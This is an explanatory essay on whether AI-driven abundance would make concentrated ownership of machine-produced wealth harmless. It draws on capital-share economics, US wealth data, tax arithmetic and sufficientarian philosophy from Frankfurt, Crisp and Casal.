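# Can Material Abundance Make Concentrated Control of AI Wealth Safe?

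## How AI could enrich everyone while narrowing ownership

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make almost everyone richer while a small number of people, firms or states own and control the machines that produce the wealth. Some writers hold that this concentration would do no political harm as long as everybody had plenty. Others reply that people would still compete for things machines cannot make more of, such as the best land or the highest status, and that whoever controlled the wealth could take back what they handed out. Both sides start from the same economics of how a society can grow much richer while ownership narrows.

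Income, ownership and control are different things. Income is what a person receives over a period from wages, assets or the state. Ownership is the stock of assets a person holds at one moment, such as a house, a pension or shares in a company. Control is the power to decide how those assets are used. A nurse who rents a flat and has no savings has income without ownership. Someone with a little money in an index fund owns small pieces of many companies but controls none of them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, can decide what the company does with its wealth. He could have it paid out to him, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (June 2026), but he prefers to have Meta build more data centres.

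### Why piling up capital has so far raised wages

Capital is everything productive besides human labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors, a factory's equipment or a data centre. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, and in rich countries it has mostly been between 20% and 40%. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or spendthrift heirs reduce it. In their December 2025 reply, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

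Trammell and Patel's account of the past depends on how fast the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers earn more. Trammell and Patel also imagine a desert in which a few people own every oasis. One owner who digs a new well gains by it. But if all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger proportion than the quantity rises. The owners as a group end up with less than they began with, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks the water.

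The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage by which firms raise their capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. If capital per worker doubles, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/σ). Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and labour with 60%. With σ at 0.5, the doubling cuts the capital share to 25%. With σ at 2, it lifts the share to about 49%. Capital and labour are complements (strictly, "gross complements") when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Wages can rise in both cases, but as capital per worker grows, they lag behind the owners' income when σ is above 1.

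There is strong evidence that capital and labour are complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, capital's share of income tends to be smaller where there is more capital per worker. Inventors have also mostly designed machines to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input.

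### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean a state of technology in which capital is abundant and machines can supply every good and service, or a close substitute, so that labour no longer limits production. People might still work, and wages might even be high. Human pianists could still give concerts, for example, as long as audiences found machine-made alternatives close enough that they did not devote a growing share of their spending to human performances.

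If robots can build and run other robots without human labour, they stay useful as they multiply. The return on capital then no longer collapses as capital accumulates, and capital's share of income climbs towards 100%. But if some important human step remained a bottleneck, demand for it would soar, and labour's share could rise.

A rising capital share does not by itself make workers poorer. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo explains why with a formal model. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replicate any kind of human work, and that the total supply of computing power, Q, grows without limit. In the simplest version, output settles at A × (Q + H), where H is the computing power needed to replicate everything people do and A is the output from each unit of computing power. Human work then earns exactly the value of the computing power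 it saves, which is A × H in total. That total is positive but stops growing, while Q keeps growing, so labour's share of income, H / (Q + H), shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before the transition. Some workers could always move to a zone without advanced AI and produce what they produced before. If workers as a whole earned less than that, moving a few of them into such a zone would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

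Restrepo acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which is that the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AI would expand the supply of both, and that the total of wages and returns on land would still rise. That would benefit landowners more than tenants. The result also applies only to workers as a group. The wage for a particular skill can drop abruptly when machines take over the last task that kept that skill scarce.

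Absolute welfare, meaning how well off a person is regardless of what others have, could improve for most workers while nearly all the growth went to the owners of machines.

### Who owns the capital now

Few Americans own much wealth. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) put the bottom half of US households at less than 3% of the country's wealth. According to Federal Reserve data reported by CBS News, the top 1% held 31.7% in the third quarter of 2025. That was the highest share since the series began in 1989, and about as much as the bottom 90% held together.

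Ownership of company shares is even more concentrated. By Trammell and Patel's figures for 2023, the richest 1% of households owned 54% of American-owned public stock, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no stock. The bottom half still owned only 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), so a rally driven by AI affects the country's wealth more than earlier booms did, but very little of the gain goes to the poorer half.

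The poorer half holds about half of its wealth in housing. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is close to the worst asset to hold through a leap in automation, because it doesn't produce chips or shelter robots, and land is usually a small part of its price. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture.

To summarise inequality in one number, economists use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these values:

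| Distribution | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US public stock | over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, illustrative | 0.95 |

If all income went to capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, income would be distributed like wealth, and US income inequality would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further, because company shares would gain value and cheap houses would not. They give 0.95 as an example of where it might settle, but it would settle only if everyone paid the same tax rate, avoided sudden losses, saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

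Families probably wouldn't all save at the same rate or earn the same returns. Suppose two families each own 100 and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything it earns and the other spends half. After fifty years the first family owns about 11,700 and the second about 1,150. In an economy that needs workers, growing fortunes would lower returns and raise wages, so the gap would matter less. Full automation removes this effect. The rich also tend to earn higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing firms often stay private, where ordinary savers can seldom invest directly. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

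Other equalising forces would weaken as well. New entrepreneurs now displace old fortunes, but that would stop once the entrepreneurs were AI systems owned as capital. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years by putting underused workers to better use, and they would lose that advantage too. Trammell and Patel conclude that little except a steep, worldwide tax on capital could stop wealth from concentrating, though they think a democracy could keep political power widely shared if it planned for it.

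### What the result depends on

Economists disagree about whether full automation will happen. In his discussion with Patel, Trammell said that in a sense nothing has yet been fully automated. When labor at every step of the supply chain is counted, capital receives only about half of the value of American computers and electronics.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argued in the same discussion that people may keep paying for goods and services because a human provides them. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print and valued a one-off far more when a person had made it than when AI had. When they learned that 500 copies existed, the human-made print lost much of its value and the AI print lost none, which Imas reads as evidence that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. It is hard to generalise from one experiment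 on art to accountancy or nursing, and Imas stresses that nobody has collected the data needed to settle the question. Trammell replies that people have historically invented new things to buy. He gives the example of a Mongolian economist centuries ago, who might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yoghurt and would then spend everything else on singers, yet singers remained a tiny part of the economy. Trammell expects the same to happen again but grants that it could go either way.

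Another objection accepts that machines will replace labour more easily but questions how far this will go. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds a rising capital share plausible and a share near 100% far less so. To get near 100%, either labour must become perfectly replaceable, with no task left in which people hold an advantage, or capital must accumulate for ever. The latter requires that the return on capital, after replacing what wears out or becomes obsolete, always exceed what savers demand for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. Rapid progress makes this harder, because the advances that make AI a better substitute for workers also make last year's AI worth less. Albrecht therefore adds a middle case, in which the capital share rises to perhaps 50%, 60% or 70% and stops.

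Restrepo's model assumes that computing power grows forever, so it is no answer to this objection. The predicted direction of change is better supported than the predicted end state.

Current statistics are compatible with several of these stories. Workers received 53.0% of the output of US business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Employees' pay and benefits across the whole economy were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Corporate profits took a record share (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

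AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in labour's share so far. The share held between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, long before today's AI, according to Barr in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online listed weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Imas pointed to changes in accounting and to a paper that finds no fall when the method is held constant. Barr said in a November 2026 speech reported by IANS that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, though in July he had noted some evidence that young people were finding it harder to enter certain jobs. Real hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, even as labour's share reached its low. Workers gained a little while owners gained more, a mild version of the future this section describes.

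### A toy economy and three tests

Suppose a country's output grows a hundredfold while its population stays constant, but the share of output going to the poorer half collapses.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 10,000 |
| Poorer half's share | 15% | 0.5% |
| Poorer half's income | 15 | 50 |
| Richer half's income | 85 | 9,950 |
| Richer half's income as a multiple of the poorer half's | 5.7 | 199 |

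The poorer half is more than three times as rich as before, and its share could have fallen to 0.15% without making it poorer in absolute terms. But its relative position, meaning its income compared with other people's, is far worse. Had it kept its original 15% share, it would now have 1,500.

The toy economy's numbers illustrate an extreme case, in which nearly all income comes from capital. If that capital were distributed like American stock today, the poorer half would receive about 1% of income, and a gap in saving rates could lower that share further. In Albrecht's middle case, where labour still earns 30% of income, the poorer half's share could fall to 0.5% only if it received less than a sixtieth of all wages and nothing from any other source.

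Whether such an outcome is politically harmless depends on what "harmless" means, and the word covers three separate tests.

The contentment test is whether people are satisfied with what they have. Fifty is a lot to someone who remembers living on fifteen, but it may feel like very little to someone who looks at the other half.

The withdrawal test is whether anyone could take the benefits away. The table doesn't show how people would receive the 50. It might come as wages, as dividends on shares they own, or as a payment that a government or company chooses to make and could choose to stop.

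The decision test is whether a few people decide for everyone else what the machines build, which laws pass, and who may run for office. People could be content with payments that a ruler might end tomorrow. They could also hold shares that nobody can confiscate and still have no say in how the owners of the other 9,950 use their wealth.

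## The case that abundance is enough

People who think abundance would make concentrated ownership safe make three different claims. Some say AI will not raise inequality much. Others say inequality will rise enormously but will not matter, because everyone will have plenty. Still others say it will matter, but a small tax on a vast economy could offset it. Writers often switch between these claims, although they rest on different assumptions and sometimes conflict.

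### Why inequality might not rise much

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the first claim in April 2026 in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*. The paper addresses the fear that three or four AI companies will pocket the gains. If US output rose from $27 trillion to $100 trillion by 2050, those companies would have to take roughly the whole increase as profit for this to happen. ITIF finds that far-fetched because car makers, hotels and insurers would still exist, and AI companies would have to compete for their business.

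ITIF also doubts that AI will do every job. It argues that undertakers, kindergarten teachers, plumbers, nurses and carpenters will keep their work however capable robots become. Where automation removes jobs, prices fall, and customers spend their savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere. ITIF rejects the worry that AI will mostly raise the pay of people who already earn a lot. If AI eliminated half the jobs held by lawyers, consultants and psychiatrists, poorer households would pay less for those services and fewer people would earn high salaries.

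The point about professional pay is good, but it concerns the gap between workers. Competition would hold down AI companies' profits, yet the hotels and insurers that buy the AI also have shareholders, and the richest tenth of households own nearly all the shares. If those firms replaced staff with AI and kept part of the saving, that money would go to the same households. ITIF's case therefore rests mostly on its claim that robots will never do some jobs, which it supports only by arguing that those jobs are complex and robots have a long way to go.

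### Why great inequality might not matter

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson replies to the essay by Trammell and Patel and asks whether owning the robots matters if "every material desire is already met". He reasons that if no jobs remain for people, robots must be able to do every job for everyone, so everyone can have food, clothing and any service they can think of.

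The weak point in this case is that robots able to supply everybody might not supply people who have nothing to pay with. Medicine in the United States already works this way. Health spending there was $14,775 per person in 2024, nearly double what similar wealthy nations spent, yet 26.7 million people had no health insurance for all of 2025, according to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026).

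Thompson also argues that people will go on wanting other people. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1% did. Food became cheap, and the descendants of farmers moved into factory work, office work and, later, jobs such as podcasting. Thompson expects courtship, live audiences and handmade art to support their own economy, because a perfect robot-made gift will not impress anyone. He concedes that people judge their lives by comparison with others. But he argues that anyone who expects envy to persist amid abundance should also expect the desire for human company to persist, and that this desire would give people paid work.

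That is a fair reply to a pessimist, but like ITIF's claim, it concerns how much inequality will rise. If people keep paying one another, labour keeps a share of income and inequality rises less. This is no reason to think that extreme inequality would be harmless if it came.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defends extreme inequality in *Dos Capital*. He thinks Trammell and Patel's scenario is absurd but accepts its premises for the sake of argument. He sees no reason to mind if one person owns the Andromeda galaxy while another has only a comfortable flat and a million dollars. If ordinary people could enjoy $10 million a year in peace, he would be content for the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page to own galaxies, "provided there is stable political economy". Sufficientarianism, a related view in philosophy, holds that justice requires everyone to have enough and that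 inequalities above that level matter little or not at all.

Mowshowitz does not expect markets alone to deliver this abundance to everyone. Replying to the investor Garry Tan, who had argued that open markets beat redistribution, he says that even though prices would fall and quality would rise, anyone without enough capital would starve once their labour was worth nothing. He therefore wants a tax, and thinks a very small one would give everyone alive material wealth they cannot now imagine.

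The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar view in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might let even the poor "live like kings". He also points out that people could invest a basic income. If returns in the first years of an AI boom reached a thousandfold a year, someone who received $50,000 and invested half would have $25 million a year later. Returns like that are a guess, and a person who had to spend the whole payment on rent and food would have nothing to invest.

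### Promises of a universal high income

Technology leaders have turned the same idea into promises. In April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, The Washington Times (2026) reported. When users asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk replied that everyone could have one, because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. (A penthouse is an awkward example, since every building has only one top floor.)

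Musk says the cheques would not cause inflation, because the supply of goods would grow faster than the supply of money. That could hold for things robots can make in any quantity, but is less likely to for land. Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls the prediction possible but naïve and oversimplified.

By September, Musk was saying that money might not matter at all and that robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, notes that Musk has made such predictions for years and kept pushing back the date. Days later, at the White House, Musk said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone better medical care than he gets. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job," and Musk answered that jobs had always changed.

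Musk and ITIF are both reassuring, but their predictions about robots conflict. Musk expects robots to take over childcare, teaching and the care of elderly parents, while ITIF lists kindergarten teachers and nurses among the workers robots will not replace. If robots do not take over these jobs, there will be less abundance than Musk promises, but if they do, ITIF loses its main reason for expecting inequality to stay where it is.

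Other leaders have moved from favouring cash payments towards favouring shared ownership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "Make everybody an owner" in a seminar published as GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), and proposed taxes on companies and land. In an April 2026 interview he said he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now prefers to give people access to AI's computing power. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that could pay returns to citizens, though its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as early and exploratory.

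The investor Vinod Khosla asked in Fortune (2026) why anyone would still focus on efficiency under "extreme abundance". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sounds more worried. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that he wants progressive taxation and has warned billionaires that they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" if they refuse to back a good one.

### What a small levy would buy

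In the toy economy, output grows from 100 to 10,000 and the poorer half's income rises from 15 to 50. A 1% levy on all income then raises 100, as much as the whole economy produced before. If the government divides this equally among everyone, the poorer half pays 0.5 and receives 50, so it ends up with 99.5, more than six times the original 15. The richer half gives up about 0.5% of its income on net. For anyone who cares only about absolute welfare, this is a very good bargain.

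Restoring the poorer half's original 15% share of income would cost far more. The government would have to levy about 29% on everyone and pay it out in the same way. So a low levy is enough only if we already accept that the gap between the halves does not matter much.

The bargain also depends on how much the economy has grown by the time wages disappear. Suppose the poorer half earned nothing, and the government wanted to replace its whole former income of 15 through equal payments to everyone.

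| Growth in output | Output | A 1% levy raises | Levy needed to replace the poorer half's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 30% |
| Twofold | 200 | 2 | 15% |
| Tenfold | 1,000 | 10 | 3% |
| Hundredfold | 10,000 | 100 | 0.3% |

Musk's "several orders of magnitude" would put the economy in the bottom row or beyond it. If machines took most jobs while output had only doubled, replacing the lost income would take a levy fifty times as heavy as in the bottom row, and a government would have to pass it during the upheaval.

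### When could AI profits pay for a basic income?

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, tries to estimate how productive AI must become before the public's share of AI profits and rents could pay every US adult $12,000 a year. Rents are income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to bring it into use. The payments would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or 11% of national output.

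The payment is affordable when

B/Y ≤ Θ × (1 − c) × R

B/Y is the payment as a share of output. Θ is the fraction of capital's income that the public captures, c is the fraction of that lost to operating costs, and R is capital's share of output, which rises as AI improves. Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5%, in line with estimates of the effective federal tax rate on US corporations. He assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that humans do the rest, and that no new kinds of job appear, so that the estimate describes a bad case for workers. He also treats tasks as complements, so the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck.

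Nayebi concludes that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation, with no additional taxes. Assuming AI had no advantage in 2025, it would reach that level around 2028 if its capability doubled every year, 2031 if it doubled every two years, 2038 if every five, and 2052 if every ten.

The formula does not support that conclusion. The threshold of about five assumes that half of the public's take is lost to costs, which leaves the government 7.25% of capital's income. Even if capital received all of the country's income, this would be 7.25% of output, and the payment costs 11%. At Nayebi's threshold, capital's share would have to be about 150% of output, which is impossible. With costs at 20%, the lowest figure he mentions, capital would still need about 95% of all income.

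The idea could work with a higher public share. If the public captured a third of capital's income and half of that went on costs, capital would need about 66% of output, which is within the middle case that Albrecht considers plausible. At that public share, Nayebi estimates that AI would need about three times the capability of earlier automation. So AI might well be able to fund a modest basic income, but only after a government had more than doubled its share of capital's income.

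Nayebi also finds that monopoly makes the payment easier to fund, because it creates larger profits to tax. The threshold rises steeply as the number of AI firms goes from one to about five and barely changes beyond ten. So the competition that ITIF counts on to limit AI companies' profits would also shrink the profits a levy could tax, though customers would gain something through lower prices.

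### Who would set and collect the levy

Each claim depends on a different view of government.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it assumes about a levy |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not raise inequality much | ITIF; Thompson, on paid human work | No new levy is needed |
| Inequality will rise but will not matter | Thompson, on abundance; Mowshowitz | Thompson names no levy; Mowshowitz wants a very small one that a government can enforce |
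| Inequality will matter but is cheap to offset | Altman, through shared ownership; Musk, for lost wages | A government sets the rate, collects from the owners and keeps paying |

Setting the rate is a political decision even when the rate is low. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) cites industry estimates that AI companies might donate between 1% and 5% of their shares to a public fund, while a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require 50%. A 1% donation would raise much less than the toy economy's 1% levy, because it would bring in 1% of the AI companies' profits and nothing from the rest of the economy. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies would also decide how much to give.

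The tax would also be difficult to collect. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, told Altman in the 2022 seminar that he loved the idea of making everybody an owner, but warned that if a tax covered only companies and land, people would move their money into gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a company's share price is easy to observe, and that yachts do not compound.

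Mowshowitz acknowledges that his small tax works only "if you can actually stay in control and enforce that tax". He expects heavy redistribution if democratic control over capital survives. If it does not, the outcome depends on whoever has taken over, and payments to people with no bargaining power amount to charity. A commenter on his post objected that he treats political stability as a given, when large inequality may itself destroy stability because people with no stake in the existing order stop defending it. If private wealth can also buy influence, the owners may be able to lower the tax.

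### Whether property rights would survive

Thompson finds it odd to imagine humans still controlling a fantastically capable AI under the property law of 2025. He expects ideas about ownership to change considerably as abundance arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares relying on human property law in such a world to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, adds that ownership has not historically survived changes of this size.

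This weakens the forecast that the heirs of today's investors will own nearly everything forever, which at first helps the optimists. But a levy needs a state that can enforce claims against the owners of the machines. A citizen's share in a public fund is also property, so any upheaval that could cancel a billionaire's title could cancel that share too.

The objection could help either side, depending on who rewrites the rules. Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will step in, because competition between AI companies may keep any one of them from overriding normal democratic rules, and voters might grow less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. In that case property rights would change to share wealth more widely, and the optimists would be right. If a small group commanding the most capable AI rewrote the rules, or if AI systems came to hold most of the capital,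 everybody else would keep only what the new owners chose to leave them.

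## Sufficientarianism: does inequality stop mattering once everyone has enough?

Mowshowitz can be relaxed about someone else owning a galaxy only if the gaps between people stop mattering above some level of comfort. The modern argument for such a level starts with philosopher Harry Frankfurt's paper *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), which he later reworked for his book *On Inequality* (2015).

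### Frankfurt on having enough

Frankfurt claimed that economic equality has no moral importance in itself. What matters is that everyone has enough, and if everyone did, nothing would be wrong with some people having more. He thought people confuse the two concerns. Someone who sees a destitute family living next door to a rich one feels that something is badly wrong, but the wrong is how the poor family lives, and it would be just as bad if the rich neighbours moved away. Most people are unmoved by the gap between the comfortable and the very rich. Frankfurt also thought that caring about equality for its own sake does harm, because it draws people's attention away from what they need for the life they want and towards what others have.

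A common economic argument for equality relies on diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra pound does a person less good than the one before. If that holds for everyone, and if everyone benefits equally from the same income, then moving a pound from a richer person to a poorer one always raises the total benefit, so an equal split would do the most good. Frankfurt rejected both assumptions. He argued that people benefit differently from the same income, and that an extra pound sometimes does more good than the one before. For example, a person saving up for something gets little from each pound until the final one makes the purchase possible.

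In one of Frankfurt's examples, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. An equal split gives everyone four units, so all ten die, while giving five units each to eight people saves those eight.

The example shows that equality can be a terrible aim when there is too little, but it shows much less about plenty. With 10,000 units, an equal split would save all ten people. So would giving nine people five units each and the tenth the other 9,955. Frankfurt holds that nothing of moral importance separates these two outcomes, but the forty-unit case doesn't support that, because nobody in it has anything to spare. Similarly, the attack on diminishing marginal utility shows only that a pound does not *always* do more good in poorer hands. It would still be surprising if the pound did no more good on average in the toy economy, where the poorer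 half has 50 and the richer half 9,950.

In Frankfurt's 1987 paper, a person has enough money if they are content, or have good reason to be content, with no more than they have. Their life may still be unsatisfying, but not because they lack money. This standard covers only money. Someone who lives comfortably on an allowance that a patron could stop tomorrow may meet it and still have a good deal to blame on the patron. Frankfurt's standard therefore addresses the contentment test but leaves the withdrawal and decision tests open.

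In *On Inequality*, Frankfurt argues that equality is not good in itself, but he grants that an egalitarian economic policy might be indispensable for "various desirable social and political ends". He also grants that aiming at equality might be the most practical way of ensuring that everyone has enough. Defences of trillionaires that cite Frankfurt should include these concessions.

### Crisp's threshold of compassion

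Frankfurt relied on readers sharing the feeling that gaps among the well-off are unimportant. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, tries to explain why such gaps are unimportant.

Crisp first argues that equality has no value of its own. Suppose that in one society half the people score 99 for how well their lives go and the other half score 100. In another society everyone scores 9. Anyone who values equality for its own sake must think the second society is better in some way, even though everyone in it is worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. His alternative was prioritarianism, the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are.

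Crisp then looks for a version of prioritarianism that gives sensible answers. Suppose lifting someone from level 1 to level 2 is worth 100 points, lifting someone from 2 to 3 is worth 99, and each further level is worth one point less. Lifting ten people in misery from 1 to 51 is then worth 37,750 points. Giving 15,000 people a really good chocolate that lifts each of them from 98 to 99 is worth 45,000, so this version favors the chocolates. A prioritarian can avoid this by letting the number of people count for less the better off they are. Crisp answers with the Beverly Hills case, in which somebody has fine wine to give away.

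| | 10 rich people | 10,000 super-rich people |
|---|---|---|
| No wine | 80 | 90 |
| Lafite 1982 for the rich | 82 | 90 |
| Latour 1982 for the super-rich | 80 | 92 |

A prioritarian who discounts the number of beneficiaries steeply enough must give the wine to the ten people at 80 rather than the ten thousand at 90. Crisp finds this absurd. He thinks there would be no reason to favour the people at 80 even if the two groups were the same size, because being worse off than someone else gives people no special claim once their lives go well enough.

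To say where special claims end, Crisp borrows Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who enters into everybody's situation without taking sides. A compassionate spectator would care more about people the worse off they were, but only while they were badly off. So Crisp gives absolute priority to nontrivial benefits for people below the threshold at which compassion begins. These benefits matter more the larger they are, the more people receive them, and the worse off those people are. Above the threshold nobody has priority, and Crisp suggests we might simply add up the benefits.

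The scores in this case measure how well someone's whole life goes. A person at 80 already has whatever friendship, security and freedom a good life requires. A person with a large income may lack these things, so we cannot assume that the Beverly Hills verdict also holds for a society where everyone merely has a large income.

The Beverly Hills case also differs from any real distribution of wealth. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, answered the case on behalf of equality. Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, replied that Temkin had treated it as something that could happen in our own world, when its purpose was to isolate the relevant factors. That is a fair defence of a thought experiment, but it limits what the experiment can prove. The super-rich in the case get better wine, but they don't buy newspapers or fund election campaigns, and the ten rich people don't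 depend on them for an income.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

Casal (2007), in *Why sufficiency is not enough*, divided sufficientarianism into a positive and a negative thesis. The positive thesis is that it is especially important that people reach a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that certain further distributive demands, such as equality or priority for the worse off, do not apply above that threshold.

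Almost everyone can accept the positive thesis. Egalitarians want people out of poverty too. The argument that abundance makes concentrated ownership harmless needs more:

1. AI will bring everyone up to the threshold.
2. Once everyone has reached it, the distribution of anything left over does not matter.
3. Concentrated ownership is only an unequal distribution of what is left over.
4. So concentrated ownership does not matter.

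The positive thesis gives us a reason to hope that step 1 comes true, but it doesn't support step 2, which is the negative thesis. Someone could believe that ending poverty is the most urgent task in politics and still think it outrageous for one family to own everything else. Step 3 usually goes unstated, and a sufficientarian can reject it while accepting steps 1 and 2.

Casal's main objection is to step 2. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* recounts that Frankfurt traced the harms people blame on inequality to some people having too little in absolute terms. Casal answered that this does not show that the distribution of extra resources is unimportant once everyone has enough. Inequality among people who have enough could still be bad for a different reason.

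Suppose the poorer half of the toy economy has 50 in total and needs 30 for everyone in it to have enough. The government needs 20 for flood defences that protect everyone equally. It could take all 20 from the poorer half, leaving them with exactly enough, or from the richer half, leaving them with 9,930. Nobody falls below the threshold in either case. If the negative thesis is true and distribution above the threshold does not matter, neither tax is better than the other.

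Crisp could avoid this conclusion by adding up benefits above the threshold. Losing 20 is serious for the poorer half and almost nothing for the richer half, so the richer half should pay. But then income gaps still matter after everyone has enough, because the same income does more good for some people than for others. Crisp denies only that gaps in *welfare* matter above the threshold. Frankfurt has weaker grounds for objecting to the first tax bill, because he rejects the general rule that money does more for the poor.

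According to Farrelly's summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

### Where the threshold lies

A higher threshold makes it easier to believe that inequality above it is harmless, but harder to bring everyone up to it. A threshold of bare subsistence would be cheap to reach, but few people would say that nothing matters above it. Crisp rejects even a threshold at which people's needs are met, because compassion would still favour giving more to a group in a rich society who were very poor but had everything they needed. A basic income of $12,000 a year, the figure in Nayebi's model, might cover needs without coming close to Crisp's threshold.

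Crisp suggests that "eighty years of high-quality life on this planet" is plausibly more than enough for any being. Many people do not get that now, and money alone will not give it to them. By this standard, the negative thesis would apply only once AI had brought everyone good health as well as cheap goods.

Even this level might not stay fixed. Crisp asks whether an impartial spectator who knew of trillions of beings with far better lives than ours would think that the people of Beverly Hills had enough, and admits that this is hard to answer. AI could make the question practical. Suppose new medicine let people live three hundred healthy years, but only the owners of the machines could afford it. Crisp would still want others to have the treatment, because it would benefit them, but would deny that people who had already lived eighty good years had any special claim to it. Many readers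 will find that hard to accept, and will conclude that what counts as enough depends partly on what is possible.

Critics also doubt that any exact level can matter so much. The philosopher Richard Arneson could not see how to pick out one level at which a person has "enough". Crisp answers that compassion provides a principled reason for a threshold. It does, but he still has to set the level by intuition, and where he sets it makes a large difference. With the threshold at 25, his principle favours lifting a single person from 22 to 24 over lifting a whole group from 26 to 100. Crisp accepts this result because he thinks there is something special about helping a person who is badly off.

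Some sufficientarians instead try to get as many people as possible over the threshold. This can oddly favour a small benefit to someone just below the threshold over a large benefit to someone far below it. A government that judged its AI dividend by the number of people lifted above a poverty line could have the same bias.

Strict priority for people below the threshold can also be extremely demanding. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, points out that rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below it. If relieving their suffering always takes priority over small benefits to everyone else, society has to spend all its spare resources on harder and harder cases, and nobody is left with anything above the minimum.

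Strict sufficientarianism gives absolute priority to people who don't have enough. Someone who used it to defend owning a galaxy would therefore have to give the galaxy up as long as more medical research could help one desperately ill person. Abundance makes a high minimum affordable, but it also provides more money to spend on the hard cases. A sufficientarian can avoid this result by relaxing the priority, but then has to explain how much benefits to people who already have enough should count, which is the question the threshold was supposed to settle.

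### A shift in place of a cut-off

Because of these problems, some philosophers have kept the threshold and dropped the negative thesis. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, argues that we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and that once they do, our reasons for benefiting them further change in nature, which Shields calls a shift. As Timmer (2021) notes, philosophers usually define sufficientarianism by two of three theses, and the shift thesis can replace the negative thesis.

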